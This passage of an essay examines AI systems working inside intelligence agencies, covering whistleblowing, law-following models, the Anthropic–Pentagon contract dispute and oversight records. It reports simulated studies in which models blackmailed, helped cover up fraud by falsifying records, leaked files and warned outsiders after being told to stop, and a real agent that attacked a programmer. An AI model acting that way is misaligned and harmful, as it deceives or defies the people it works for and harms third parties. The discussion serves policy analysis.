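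The scenarios were fictional, and Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The high rates show what the models could do when the researchers had closed off better options, but they can't be used to estimate how often a model would do it in an office. The artificial setting may not have exaggerated the problem, though. In one experiment, Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test.

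Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the original test, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reported the research behind this improvement. As Graves summarises it, teaching the reasons for good behaviour worked far better than giving examples of it, which did little. But she calls the low blackmail rate "the wrong lesson" for intelligence agencies, which need to know whether a model is doing the job they think it is.

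She has a point, because models that pass a well-known test can still fail a new one. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes several failures in more recent models, again in simulations. Some models coached people to disclose confidential information. The researchers deliberately searched for settings that produced bad behaviour and ran each scenario 20 times per model, so they warn against using the results to rank models. They also mention one real incident, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

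### Should an AI system ever blow the whistle?

One scenario in that study shows why it is hard to decide what an AI insider should do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000 of its money. He asked the model to tell investors that $180,000 was left for them, although the company's lawyer had told him to wait until she approved the figure.

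GPT-5.5 behaved differently from run to run. In one, it sent the notices, wrote a misleading reply to an investor and removed the payment from the records. It refused only when Marcus asked it to falsify board minutes. In another, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud and passed facts from Marcus's files to the lawyer. He told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors while he was away.

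Many people would approve of that warning. But if the files were classified and the model sent them to a newspaper, Pistillo and colleagues would count the same behaviour as a leak. No agency could safely give its secrets to a system that might cover up a crime one day and expose it the next. A foreign intelligence service could also plant forged evidence of wrongdoing, hoping the model would publish real documents in response.

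Training the model never to disclose anything would make it safer to employ, but would also make it the silent worker that Forethought fears. With human staff, nobody has to decide in advance whether they should ever disclose secrets. People differ, and a government that hires thousands of them accepts a small chance that one will. Whoever trains a model has to decide, and the decision applies to every copy.

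A compromise would let the model report suspected crimes only to an inspector general or a congressional committee. This would keep secrets inside the government. But it would have done little about the telephone programme, because the officials receiving the reports already knew about it, which is also why human complaints failed.

### Models that refuse illegal orders

A model could also refuse to help without telling anyone outside the organization. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to reject attempts to give other systems hidden loyalties. Two episodes from the NSA's history suggest how much this might achieve.

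Most of the phone numbers on the NSA's alert list did not meet the FISA Court's standard. Machines are well suited to checking each number against the court's order, and an AI system that did so could have refused to use the list, or at least asked why so few numbers qualified.

The second is the telephone programme. A law-following model would have looked for legal authority and found an order signed by a federal judge. It could have refused only by putting its own reading of Section 215 above the FISA Court's. The Second Circuit later rejected that court's reading, but few people would want a government AI system to overrule judges whenever it disagrees with them.

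Forethought acknowledges that laws and instructions can conflict, and that in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal. It also acknowledges that a model may know too little about the situation to judge, and that a leader could use AI to write a persuasive justification for an illegal order. Legality is also hard to judge from an administrator's tasks, because moving a folder or restoring a backup looks the same whether or not the programme it serves is lawful.

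### When the supplier refuses

A company can also refuse on its model's behalf. In 2026 Anthropic did so over domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon began replacing it.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. The Pentagon began using a government version of Claude in March 2025, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

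On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage.

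Two courts then disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not the company's opinions. It also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

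The appeal judges' concern resembled the insider-risk argument. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might cut off its service. Anthropic replied that it could not control its models once they were on classified systems.

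That reply also shows the weakness of a supplier's refusal. The limit on surveillance existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude, so it might never have learned of a violation. Snowden, by contrast, could see what the NSA was doing. But Anthropic refused openly and in advance, without having to reveal any secrets.

The phrase "all lawful uses" has the same gap as a law-following model, because in 2013 it would have covered the telephone programme, which the FISA Court considered lawful. The Pentagon's demand is not evidence that it was planning mass surveillance, and there is a serious argument that elected leaders rather than companies should decide how the military uses its tools. That argument is much stronger when the public can find out how the government interprets the law.

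Despite the refusal, the Pentagon found other AI companies that accepted its terms, and by September it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Claude, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, so that no single company's hidden loyalties can control the armed forces. This is sensible, but it also makes any supplier that refuses easier to replace.

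Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The people who build AI models may therefore become a check on how governments use them, at least while companies still need those people. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

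### Outside inspection and the people who remain

Outside overseers could learn more from AI staff than from human staff. Graves points out that investigators can pause a model, copy it and question it in ways that no human officer would allow. If an agency kept full records of its models' instructions and actions, an inspector could see who had ordered a search and whether the model had objected. The FISA Court had no such records in 2009, when it relied on the NSA to report its own violations.

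But someone has to require the records, and the people reading them must be independent. A president can remove such people, as President Trump did when he dismissed inspectors general and PCLOB members. Overseers who approve of a programme may also keep quiet about it, as most did before 2013. Forethought wants Congress and the executive branch to build up their own technical expertise, which would help with hidden violations but would not by itself make a secret legal interpretation public.

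The simplest remedy is to keep some people in these posts. Schneier and Sanders favour using AI to help public servants, and introducing it gradually under public oversight. But if 2,000 people produce one leak in seven years, as in the earlier calculation, keeping 20 of them preserves very little of the chance that someone will speak out, especially if their superiors choose them for loyalty. Keeping hundreds would preserve more of that chance, but also more of the risk of another leak like Teixeira's.

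A small group would need a different kind of power. The agency could require the group's approval before an AI system opened a new category of records or changed who could see them, and the law could let members take objections straight to a court. They would need time to understand each request. They would also need protection from dismissal, because a leader could replace 20 people far more easily than 2,000.
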